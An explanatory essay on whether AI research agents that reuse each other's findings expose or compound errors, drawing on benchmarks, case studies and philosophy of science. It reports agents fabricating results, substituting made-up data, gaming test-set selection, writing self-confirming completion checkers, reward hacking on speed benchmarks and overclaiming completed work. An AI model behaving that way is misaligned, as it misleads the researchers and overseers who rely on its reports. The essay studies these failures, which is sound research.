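# Whether AI Systems That Build on AI-Generated Findings Expose or Compound Errors

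## How AI research agents reuse one another's findings

An AI research agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that plans research steps and carries them out with tools, for example by searching papers, running code and writing reports. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), applies the name only to systems that choose the next action themselves, without a person, in at least one stage of the work. An AI-generated finding is a result, claim, dataset or method that comes mainly from such a system. Early agents mostly worked alone, and any findings they shared went to human readers. Since 2025, developers have been connecting agents to shared archives and forums, where one agent can build on another's finding within hours.

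Whether this reuse exposes errors or compounds them is disputed. On one view, errors should not last long, because agents work around the clock and try far more follow-ups than any human field could, so some later agent will build on the false result and notice that its own numbers come out wrong. On the other view, later agents mostly accept what they read. Many of them run on the same few language models, so the tenth agent may well miss a mistake that the first one missed, and by then nine papers depend on it. Each view could be right about different mistakes. A bug that crashes the next agent's code is much easier to notice than one that makes its results look good.

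Agent Laboratory, an early system that several studies have examined, is a fair example of how an agent gets from idea to report. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes the process. A person supplies a research direction, and a "doctoral student" agent searches the preprint server arXiv and summarises the papers that look relevant. This agent and a "postdoc" agent then plan an experiment. "Engineer" agents prepare the data, and a coding module writes a program, runs it, scores the output and repairs errors until it runs out of attempts. "Professor" and student agents then write the paper. A language model grades the drafts by the reviewing criteria of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the drafts with the top grades go forward. In autonomous mode, no person intervenes along the way.

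Suppose an AI research agent reports that a new way of prompting a small model raises its score on a maths test from 70% to 74%. A second agent reuses this finding if it builds on it without setting out to check it, for instance by adding a voting step to the new prompt. In a commissioned check, someone instructs an agent to verify the finding. That agent could rerun the original code on the original questions (a reproduction), which would catch a number that the first agent copied wrongly. Or it could try the prompt on new maths questions (a replication), which would catch a gain that existed only on the original set. An agent that reuses the prompt may also do either of these, say by running the old version as a baseline, but its task doesn't require it.

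### AgentRxiv

Schmidgall and Moor built AgentRxiv, released in March 2025, so that copies of Agent Laboratory could reuse one another's papers. Each copy, or "laboratory", uploads its finished paper to a shared server, which extracts the text and basic metadata. When another laboratory reaches its literature review, it sends the server a query. A small language model converts the query and every stored paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the server returns the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's. The laboratory reads five of these and five papers from arXiv, then plans its own experiment. Each new paper is available to every other laboratory as soon as it is uploaded, without review.

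For the main test, Schmidgall and Moor gave one laboratory the goal of improving accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, through better prompting. OpenAI's o3-mini did the research, and a weaker OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, answered the problems. The laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence. GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% with no special prompting and 78.2% with the best technique from the papers, which had the model reason along several paths and combined the answers by confidence. The titles show that later papers reused earlier methods. Progressive Confidence Cascade led to an "improved" version, and Meta-Mirror Prompting led to Meta-Mirror Prompting 2. When the researchers cut off access to the earlier papers and left only arXiv, accuracy stalled at 73.4% and 73.8%, with little gain after about ten papers. Three laboratories that worked in parallel and shared their papers reached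 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers instead of 40.

These figures show the best score so far on one fixed test, so they can only go up. With 500 problems and accuracy near 75%, a single score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the best of 40 attempts would rise by luck even if every method were equally good. The run without access to earlier papers had the same advantage but still ended more than four points lower, which is decent evidence that reuse helped, though it comes from very few runs. The winning technique also helped on another test, raising scores on US medical licensing questions from 74.9% to 81.6%, but on a set of graduate-level science questions the average over five models fell from 52.2% to 51.6%.

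These results do not measure whether the earlier papers were right. A laboratory can read a paper that credits a gain to the wrong cause, add something that does work, and post a higher score. The false explanation then stays on the server, apparently supported by a successful follow-up. Schmidgall and Moor call invented results arguably the most prevalent problem they faced. The module that repairs code would sometimes delete the core of a method to get rid of an error message and leave a placeholder. Some programs printed realistic accuracy figures without running an experiment. In other cases the laboratory's plan relied on a setting that the model's interface does not allow, the repair step removed the setting, and the paper still described the method as if it had worked. Schmidgall and Moor inspected code and output by hand before they reported any accuracy, so the rise to 78.2% rests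 on experiments that took place. They did not trace how faulty papers affected the later papers that drew on them.

### Sharing in 2026

Several groups have since built larger versions of the same idea. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents post to a forum where every agent can see all results, including failures. *Agora* (2026) keeps findings in Git, the version-control system programmers use. Each contribution links to the ones it builds on, and agents can look up which claims still need verification. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that work on AI safety, are a similar system.

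*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena, a public platform for open problems in mathematics, had set new records on 11 problems. One of these concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 spheres. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 that was slightly off, another refined it and rounded it into an exact solution, and further work building on that solution reached 604. A short program can check whether such an arrangement is valid, but few research questions can be checked this way.

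ClawInstitute, a kind of social network from Harvard, relies on AI agents to criticize one another's work. The agents propose ideas, review each other's posts and revise their own, with access to more than 1,000 research tools. *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) describes a first test in which agents suggested mutations to improve a protein. The researchers already had the laboratory measurements and revealed them round by round so that the agents could adjust their next proposals. Shanghua Gao, one of the two project leads, expects agents to correct their mistakes when other agents object. Ada Fang, the other lead, worries that AI models are too similar and agree too easily, and says that coordinating them productively is still an unsolved problem.

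*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits a research project into six phases, from exploring ideas to writing the paper, and records who did each subtask, what evidence it left and how it fared in an audit. In the paper's one worked example, eight agents built a benchmark and wrote it up. The plan for the experiments began by registering results from older runs. An audit agent found the origin of some of that material poorly documented and gave the subtask a score of zero. This stopped the reuse before it reached the paper, and the system drew up a second plan. Guo and colleagues present the example as a sign that the system runs, and do not claim that the resulting research was good.

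Swarms are large groups of agents that pursue a broad goal with very little supervision. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field, some papers, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the swarms had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They have released all the work as it stood on 25 September 2026, so other agents can build on it well before any person has read it all.

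### How often the findings are wrong

The best current figures come from a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to real papers. For *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for follow-up directions that nobody had yet published. This gave 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Nine AI agents, all frontier systems as of August 2026, each wrote a paper on every problem, with access to the original code and data and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers honesty and traceability but not scientific merit. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not.

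The 84% failure rate should be read with caution, because a paper fails if it misses a single item on the list and the grader was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote 15 of the papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The gap between models is more robust than the overall rate. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the standard to 90% of the items, six of the nine agents still had no paper that passed.

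Weak self-checking is part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 runs and found that in 58, the agent had accepted thin or contradictory evidence that its work was done. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, accidentally left four out of the schedule, and then wrote a completion checker that took its list from the same schedule. As a result, the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete without counting the missing experiments.

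Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers in these papers were misplaced rather than fabricated. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings, not results. Of the remaining 211, 53 lacked proper support. Only 6 of these had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 were real numbers in the wrong place, and such errors made up 81% of unsupported claims after adjusting for how the team drew its sample. One paper credited a new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was the time in seconds that some step had taken. Elsewhere, a standard deviation was reported as an average, or one run as the mean of several. With the same adjustment, the labels imply that between a quarter and a third of the numbers in these papers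 lacked support.

An agent that reuses a number can miss this kind of error. It might check the number by searching for it in the original files, but that search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the samples. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. The table shows the share of numbers the stricter checker could tie to a source, next to the number of papers that passed the original integrity check.

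| Agent's model | Lee and colleagues: papers passing, out of 15 | Alfaqeeh and colleagues: numbers tied to a source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9% |

The figures in the last column are lower bounds, because the strict checker recognises only about a third of the numbers that do have a source. They cover 99 papers, only four of them by GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's result is still odd, because it did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the integrity items, yet the checker could trace few of its numbers to a source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the official judge checks only a few headline figures, which Opus 5.5 gets right.

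A paper can also mislead when every number in it is accurate. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory, the system behind AgentRxiv, and The AI Scientist v2, a similar system, mostly with the models each used by default in 2025. They invented a classification task that could not have been in any model's training data and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it.

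The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory also favoured results that looked good on the test set, which researchers are supposed to use only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments, ranked them by performance in training and validation, and then reversed their test scores so that the worst candidate had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterwards, while Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A later agent that retrieves a paper based on a result chosen this way sees an inflated score and no record of how many attempts were made.

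Luo and colleagues also tested how well a reader could detect such flaws by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort a balanced set of flawed and sound projects. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. AgentRxiv's search returns papers. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed in 2026, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that another agent would need to repeat a run.

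## What has to happen for an AI agent's reuse to expose an error

An agent that only reads a flawed paper has little chance of spotting the flaw, but building on the paper gives it another chance because the flaw may spoil the agent's own results. Scientists have long hoped that a similar process corrects errors in the scientific record. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, Ioannidis (2012) disputes the belief that "sooner or later" a replication will show a wrong result to be wrong.

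For reuse to expose an error, four things have to happen:

1. The error changes something that the new work depends on.
2. The agent notices that something is wrong.
3. The agent traces the trouble to the earlier finding, and not to its own code or data.
4. The agent reports the error where other users of the finding will see it.

If any of these fails, the error stays where it is. For example, if an agent finds a bug in someone's code and fixes its own copy without reporting it, the next agent will download the same bug.

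### The argument from speed and volume

Suppose again that one agent credits a new prompt with raising a maths score from 70% to 74%, but this time the gain is false because the agent's scoring program marks some wrong answers as right. Other agents then build on the prompt. The following probabilities are invented for illustration. Half of these agents write their own scoring program and get no gain from the prompt, while the other half copy the faulty program and get the same inflated score. Half of those with the lower score notice that it falls short of the reported 74%. Half of those who notice conclude that the original claim is wrong, and the rest blame their own setup. Of those who reject the claim, 80% post a warning where others will see it. The chance that one reuse exposes the error is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%.

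A 10% chance of exposing the error is poor for one agent, but there can be many agents. If 20 of them reuse the prompt independently, the chance that all 20 miss the error is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 88%. The strongest form of the argument from speed and volume is that no single agent has to be reliable, and 20 agents might finish in a day what would take a human field years.

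The argument depends on the chance of exposure per reuse being 10% for the error in question. If only one agent in 20 wrote its own scoring program, that chance would fall to 1%, and 20 reuses would expose the error 18% of the time. Getting back to 88% would take about 210 reuses. For some errors the chance is zero, however many times the finding is reused.

The 88% figure also requires the 20 agents to be independent, meaning that one agent's miss doesn't make the next agent's miss more likely. Copies of one language model might all write the same mistake into their scoring programs. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) calls AI replication of AI results "an echo" if both sides share the same underlying architecture. When agents tend to miss the same errors, the figure falls, perhaps by a lot.

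Another premise is that 20 agents choose to build on this finding and that each gets a quick, reliable signal when it does. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a study of agents that improve neural network training, concludes that fast research loops work when the agents cannot alter the metric, each trial uses limited resources, and results return soon enough to affect the next proposal. Testing a maths prompt meets all three conditions, while testing a claim about which patients respond to a drug meets none of them unless the agents settle for old data.

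The 80% figure for reporting looks too high. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents' work on 100 research tasks and found overclaiming that hid negative results in 78% of its analyses.

Even if every premise holds, 88% is only the chance that the error is ever exposed. If agents reuse the prompt one after another, the first exposure comes on average at the tenth reuse, when an average of nine other pieces of work already rest on the false gain. Faster reuse brings a correction sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of results that need correcting. If all 20 agents start on the same morning, they may all finish before anyone posts a warning.

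### What human scientists do when a reuse fails

Research by humans gives some idea of how often reuse gets through all four steps. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, interviewed 60 of the senior scientists who screen submissions for the journal *Science*. These scientists rarely repeated an experiment just to test it. They repeated the parts they needed for their own projects, aiming to "get it to work", and changed materials or steps when convenient.

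How well reuse tested the original claim depended on the field. Where laboratories share equipment and standard methods, a failure counts heavily against the claim. One condensed matter physicist expected that if one group achieved something, another should manage it within six months. In fields with variable materials and delicate techniques, a failure means much less. An endocrinologist estimated that about half of the findings his laboratory tried did not work robustly enough to be worth following up. He guessed that with full effort only 10% or 20% would fail to reproduce, so he was unwilling to call any of them wrong. His laboratory noticed the failures but moved on without tracing or reporting them.

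Researchers who do report a failed replication can find that it isn't worth the effort. A parasitologist who distrusted a paper in his field had his team repeat the work exactly, and they could not reproduce the finding. The team took two years to publish this result, and the journal neither retracted nor corrected the original paper. He told Peterson and Panofsky that he probably wouldn't do it that way again.

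These are the recollections of successful scientists, not counts of what laboratories did. Much of what held them back was a lack of time and money or a reluctance to embarrass colleagues, which matter less for agents. But an agent told to raise a score has the same reason as the endocrinologist to drop a disappointing method and try another. Unless the agent is also told to report the failure, nobody else will learn of it.

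### What a successful reuse shows

If the new work succeeds, this supports the earlier finding only to the extent that success was more likely if the finding is true than if it is false. The new odds on the finding are the old odds multiplied by the probability of success if the finding is true, divided by the probability of success if it is false.

Suppose that a reuse would succeed with probability 0.95 if the finding is true and 0.90 if it is false. A success is then only about 1.06 times as likely if the finding is true, which makes it very weak evidence. One success should raise a 50% belief in the finding to 51%. Ten independent successes multiply the odds by about 1.72, which raises the belief to 63%. If the reuse would instead succeed with probability 0.20 when the finding is false, the ratio is 4.75, and a single success raises the belief from 50% to 83%.

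| Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Belief after one success | Belief after ten successes | Belief after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 63% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% | over 99% | 6% |

A paper with ten successful follow-ups can have less support than a paper with one, if the ten would have succeeded even if the paper were wrong. This is probably common, because users adapt what they borrow until it works. The scientists Peterson and Panofsky describe would replace a missing reagent with another and count the attempt a success if they got the result. AI agents also adapt. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) cites AutoMat, earlier work in which coding agents reproduced plausible numbers while departing from the intended scientific procedure. If an agent can get the expected number with the wrong procedure, getting it is weak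 evidence that the original procedure was sound.

In a small demonstration in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey data. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both agents had to use defensible methods, but they could choose which people to include and what to adjust for. The first agent found a small, statistically significant link (p = 0.0006), and the second found essentially no link (p = 0.855).

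The demonstration has one run per side, and the two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.0045 points per unit of vitamin D, and the second agent's confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first estimate. Still, each agent found what it was told to look for, which is the problem with counting successes. An agent whose project needs the link to exist could honestly reuse the claim, analyse the same survey and find support.

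### Where the fault lies

A failed reuse may not expose an error on its own, because the failure can be blamed on whoever attempted it. In 1900 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald announced that he had made ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and offered the process to the company BASF. Paul von Hippel recounts what happened next in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*. Carl Bosch, a junior chemist at BASF, could get at most a couple of drops of ammonia out of the process, and Ostwald blamed the "know-nothing chemist". Bosch's managers sent him back to the bench, where he eventually worked out that the iron catalyst was sometimes contaminated with iron nitride, which supplied the nitrogen in the ammonia. Ostwald couldn't make the process work at BASF either, and withdrew his patent application. If Bosch had stopped at the failed attempt, it would have been his word against a famous chemist's.

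Philosophers call the general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because a prediction also rests on assumptions about the instruments, the materials and much else. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment alone cannot show which. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge.

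A failed prediction doesn't by itself show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They were right, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another undiscovered planet, Vulcan. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and nobody explained Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein.

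An agent that can't reproduce the 74% score with the maths prompt is in a similar position. The original claim may be wrong. But the agent may also have a bug in its code, the company behind the small model may have updated it, or the agent may have drawn an unlucky set of questions.

#### Can an agent escape by rerunning everything?

Unlike Duhem's physicist, an agent can run the original unchanged and then swap in its own parts one at a time, provided the earlier finding came from a program whose code and data are available. In the maths example, the score drops from 74% to 70% when the agent swaps in its own scoring program. That narrows the search to the two scoring programs. It doesn't show which one is wrong, but the agent can look at the answers on which they disagree and work out which are correct.

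Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a systematic version of this for an agent that develops spacecraft control software. Before each experiment, the agent must write down a numerical result that would count as failure, which makes a bad outcome harder to explain away. After the search, a separate audit measures how much scores vary between random seeds, reruns the best configuration on new seeds, and undoes each of the agent's edits in turn to see which ones matter. But the agent can change only a marked block of settings, which excludes the simulated physics, the dataset and the scoring, so a mistake in any of those would survive every rerun.

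Philosophers disagree about how far this method can go. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Lenhard and Winsberg argued that the parts of a global climate model interact so closely, and contain so many improvised fixes, that scientists can hardly ever tell which part caused a bad result. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) replies that scientists regularly do. In one of his cases, a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research produced surface temperatures that were too high when given new emissions data. The team ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the parts that produce clouds.

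A sceptic could still ask whether the cloud code causes all of the error or half of it, or causes it only in combination with something else. O'Loughlin replies that this objection would apply to any diagnosis, so no evidence could ever answer it. This seems right, and in practice an agent that can rerun every component avoids the Duhem–Quine problem much of the time.

Finding the error this way takes a lot of work, though, and requires access to the system that produced the result. Undoing edits one at a time will miss two faults that matter only together, and ten components have 1,024 possible combinations. The climate team also knew its own model well. O'Loughlin thinks diagnosis gets harder when scientists compare dozens of models from different institutions, because no one knows all of them in detail. An agent that inherits a finding from another agent is in a similar position, especially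 since Ding and colleagues found that most research agent systems come without the seeds or execution records needed for a rerun. An agent also can't rerun a survey that somebody else conducted in 2017, and can only reanalyse the answers.

### Four kinds of error

#### A broken function

Reuse should expose errors best when the inherited code fails outright, because the new work can't continue and the error message usually identifies the line at fault. Even then, an agent can miss the error. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to predict rainfall and wrote code with a setting that LightGBM, a machine-learning library, no longer accepts. An error handler the agent had written caught the failure without passing it on, and the agent generated nearly the same code 72 more times. Only 2 of its 74 attempts were valid. After the researchers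 added a component that records such errors and bans the pattern, 31 of 39 attempts were valid. The agent made this mistake itself, but an error handler would hide an inherited one in the same way.

A broken function is harder to detect through reuse if it doesn't crash. *Organon* (2026) presents a system that searches for better programs while revising its own search method. In one run, every time the system thinned out its candidate programs, it kept the five weakest and dropped the strongest. The code didn't crash, and a diagnosis of the run's history revealed the fault. An agent that reused one of the surviving programs would have had a mediocre program and no reason to suspect the selection step.

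An agent can also repair an error well without reporting it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days and tested each version on a set of research tasks. The scoring script for one task had a fault that made it crash on every test case whenever a single case failed. The agent traced the fault correctly, and its final version included a small patch to get round it. But the patch was in the agent's own code, so another agent using the same script would run into the same crash.

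#### A wrong constant in a simulation

A number can be badly wrong for years without affecting anyone who uses it. After the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber planned to pay Germany's war reparations with gold from seawater. An 1878 article had put the gold concentration at 65 micrograms per litre. According to von Hippel, Haber's laboratory developed several extraction methods, one of which would have paid for itself at that concentration. The chemistry worked, and only the profit depended on the figure. Haber's backers built him a laboratory on an ocean liner, and at sea in 1923 he found that the true concentration was more than 10,000 times lower.

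Simulations can also hide errors, because modellers adjust some settings until the output matches known data. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues that this tuning, along with quick fixes that nobody fully understands, gradually erodes the separation between a simulation's parts. If a constant is wrong, tuning may introduce an error in another setting that offsets the mistake. An agent that reuses the simulation under similar conditions will then get good results, so success is almost as likely with the wrong constant as with the right one. If the agent corrects only the constant, its results get worse, and it may well decide that the old value was right.

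Reusing a finding under different conditions tests it much better than reusing it under the original ones. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), agents simulated interacting waves. A numerical smoothing setting that was safe for smooth waves was far too weak for waves with a steep front. The agents recorded this limit, and a later agent simulating a steep front cited the record and rejected the old setting. The failure was easy to see because the simulated flow swung to impossible values. A constant that is 5% off would seldom cause such an obvious failure.

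#### A spurious small gain on a benchmark

Among findings that agents build on, reuse is worst at exposing errors when the claimed gain is small. In a typical example from *Organon*, a program had a recorded score of 3.29, but when the system ran the official evaluation four more times on the unchanged file, it got 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15. An agent that picks the best of many such scores will often pick a lucky one. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) names three ways in which false improvements get through when agents reuse one benchmark: they choose the best of several candidates in a round, test repeatedly on the same questions, and design new candidates in response to earlier scores on those questions.

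The danger of mistaking noise for a real gain grows as a project matures, because real gains get smaller while the noise stays the same. *Rehearse* (2026) analysed the logs of an automated research system and found that 70% of changes improved the score in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. Among the changes that helped, the average gain shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%, so some of the later gains are presumably luck.

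An agent that builds on a false 0.3% gain loses almost nothing, because the total still goes up if the agent's own idea is good. This is the 0.95 against 0.90 case from the table, in which even ten successes prove little. Srikanth and colleagues warn that when their system wrongly accepts a rewrite, all later rewrites start from it. One version of their agent penalised candidates far from the median of the top group, to guard against lucky high scores, but the penalty never changed the ranking and so never changed which candidate the agent chose.

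Reuse can expose a spurious gain if someone measures it again in its new setting. Srikanth and colleagues did this with GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Their agents wrote kernels to do well on an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernels into the training loops of three neural networks and checked how much of the speedup survived. For the original agent, 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network counted as reward hacking, meaning the score improved without a matching improvement in real use. The rate fell to 32% for the final version of the agent. The researchers could detect the reward hacking because they compared speeds with and without each kernel, which a user who simply installed a kernel would not have done.

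#### A false negative that nobody builds on

Sometimes an agent wrongly reports that an idea doesn't work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that failed in its early attempts to build a detector, then wrote up a negative result arguing that no such detector could exist. The researchers had required a paper and offered no way to abstain, which may have pushed the agent to do this. Agents also miss true conclusions because of errors in running experiments. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists unsound code, experiments cut down to very few samples, and runs that end before the experiment takes place.

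Making reuse easier would not expose this error, because agents that believe the report work on something else. With zero reuses, the chance of exposing the error is 1 − 0.9^0 = 0, no matter how many agents there are or how fast they work.

Sharing failures can even make errors less likely to be exposed. In Wang's system, a curator agent turns each failed attempt into a short record, and later agents must adopt or reject the records before they plan an experiment. The records can recommend that others abandon a route, so that a project tries each failed route only once. This helps when the records are right. On three new wave problems, agents with the negative records solved all three and agents without any records solved none, though that is a tiny sample. But if a record is wrong, trying the route only once means that nobody finds out. Human scientists who don't publish their failures waste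 a lot of each other's time, but as a result somebody else will eventually try the same thing again.

A single failed run is also weak evidence against an idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave one agent four attempts at a problem whose solution depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, and the agent found the change in two of them. If a good idea succeeds only half the time when an agent tries it, and a bad idea never does, one failure should lower a 50% belief that the idea is good to 33%. Three independent failures would lower it to 11%.

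In Wang's records, a curator can label a failure "inconclusive", recommend another try, and limit the finding to the conditions in which the failure occurred. In one task, three attempts with a neural network ran out of time on an ordinary processor, and the record gave processing time as the cause. An agent that read only "neural network failed" might avoid neural networks on a machine where they would run well.

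An AI system finds a false negative only if it decides to revisit a result it rejected. *Organon* did this within a single run. Its review found that the system had long ago discarded the program that scored best on one measure, and that this program's only offspring was the ancestor of all the current leaders. The system then changed its search to breed from the archive of discarded programs as well. This required keeping the old programs and their scores, and using some of its budget on candidates that had already lost.

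## How well AI agents find errors when asked to check

Asking an agent to check a finding avoids some of the problems that arise when an agent simply builds on it, because the check produces a verdict that someone will presumably read. The strongest evidence that AI can correct the scientific record quickly comes from such checks. Most of that evidence concerns papers by human scientists, and agents are much better at repeating an analysis than at noticing its errors.

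### Rerunning the authors' code

Social scientists often publish data and code with their papers, so an agent can run the code and check whether it reproduces the published numbers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built a benchmark of 221 such tasks from 54 papers for *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). They kept only results that were the same in three manual runs, and added ten tasks that no one could complete because data or code were missing. The agents worked without web access, on files that no longer named the paper or its authors.

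Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got 93.4% of the tasks right with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% with GPT-5.3-Codex, from about the same time. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex often got stuck on obstacles such as a missing software package or a file path that existed only on the original author's computer, and it gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks. Claude Code got past all of these obstacles. The agents probably weren't reciting results from memory, because they did about as well on papers published after their training data ended.

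Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks, so every wrong answer concerned a result that does reproduce. The share of papers with a wrong answer can therefore be read as a false-alarm rate, although the study doesn't present it that way. An editor who treated any mismatch as a sign of a faulty paper would have wrongly suspected 22% of the papers when using Claude Code and 64% when using Codex. Even excluding the cases where Codex produced nothing, it got at least one answer wrong in about half of the papers.

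Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper included in the files. Overall scores rose slightly, to 94.5% and 65.4%, but the agents got worse at recognising the impossible tasks. Claude Code recognised them only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. Claude Code's exact rate is uncertain because it rests on only 30 verdicts (ten tasks, three runs each), 11 of them wrong. Still, this is a bad sign, because an agent checking a finding will usually have the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the prompt could push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the published result.

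AI did much worse in an earlier experiment. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social-science paper, look for coding errors and suggest further tests of those results. A third of the teams used no AI, a third could use ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had to let ChatGPT lead.

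| Average per team | No AI | ChatGPT as assistant | ChatGPT in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

People took part in the work behind the 37% figure, although it is sometimes taken as the success rate of AI working alone. They had to pass everything through a chat window without reading the paper, the data or the code. ChatGPT's built-in tool ran Python, while the teams had chosen to work in Stata or R, two statistics packages. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, about two years older than those Alizadeh and colleagues tested. Claude Code, by contrast, opened the files itself, ran the original code and fixed it when it broke.

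Better models also account for much of the gap. On CORE-Bench, an earlier test of reproduction, the same agent software solved 19% of the hardest tasks with GPT-4o and 51% with Claude Opus 4.1. The 37% and 78% figures are therefore compatible, and the newer one better reflects what current agents can do.

The same can't be said with confidence about finding coding errors. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams assisted by ChatGPT, and seven times as many as teams led by it. Much of that advantage came from the human-only teams that worked in Stata, and the numbers vary a lot between teams. All three groups did poorly, and the average team missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. AI-led teams did not report significantly more false errors than the others, and many AI-led teams reported no errors at all. Agents may have improved since 2024, but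 the 93% from Alizadeh and colleagues isn't evidence of that, because their agents were reproducing results, not looking for bugs.

### Rebuilding the analysis from scratch

An agent that checks a paper by rerunning its code also reproduces any bugs in that code. In April 2026, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tried a more independent check in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, giving agents the original data but having them write the analysis themselves. For each paper, a language model described the method without any results and copied the results tables with every number blanked out. An agent that never saw the paper or its original code then wrote a program to fill in each table.

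In early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often copied them. Kohler and colleagues therefore hid the results and checked the agents' work for forbidden files and for numbers written into a program without any calculation to produce them.

Human researchers had reproduced the results of all 48 papers, which were mostly from economics and political science. The agents had only a prose description to work from, while the original code averaged more than 5,000 lines per paper. The best three agents' estimates had the same sign as the published ones over 85% of the time and fell within the published 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. The best agent was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source agent framework.

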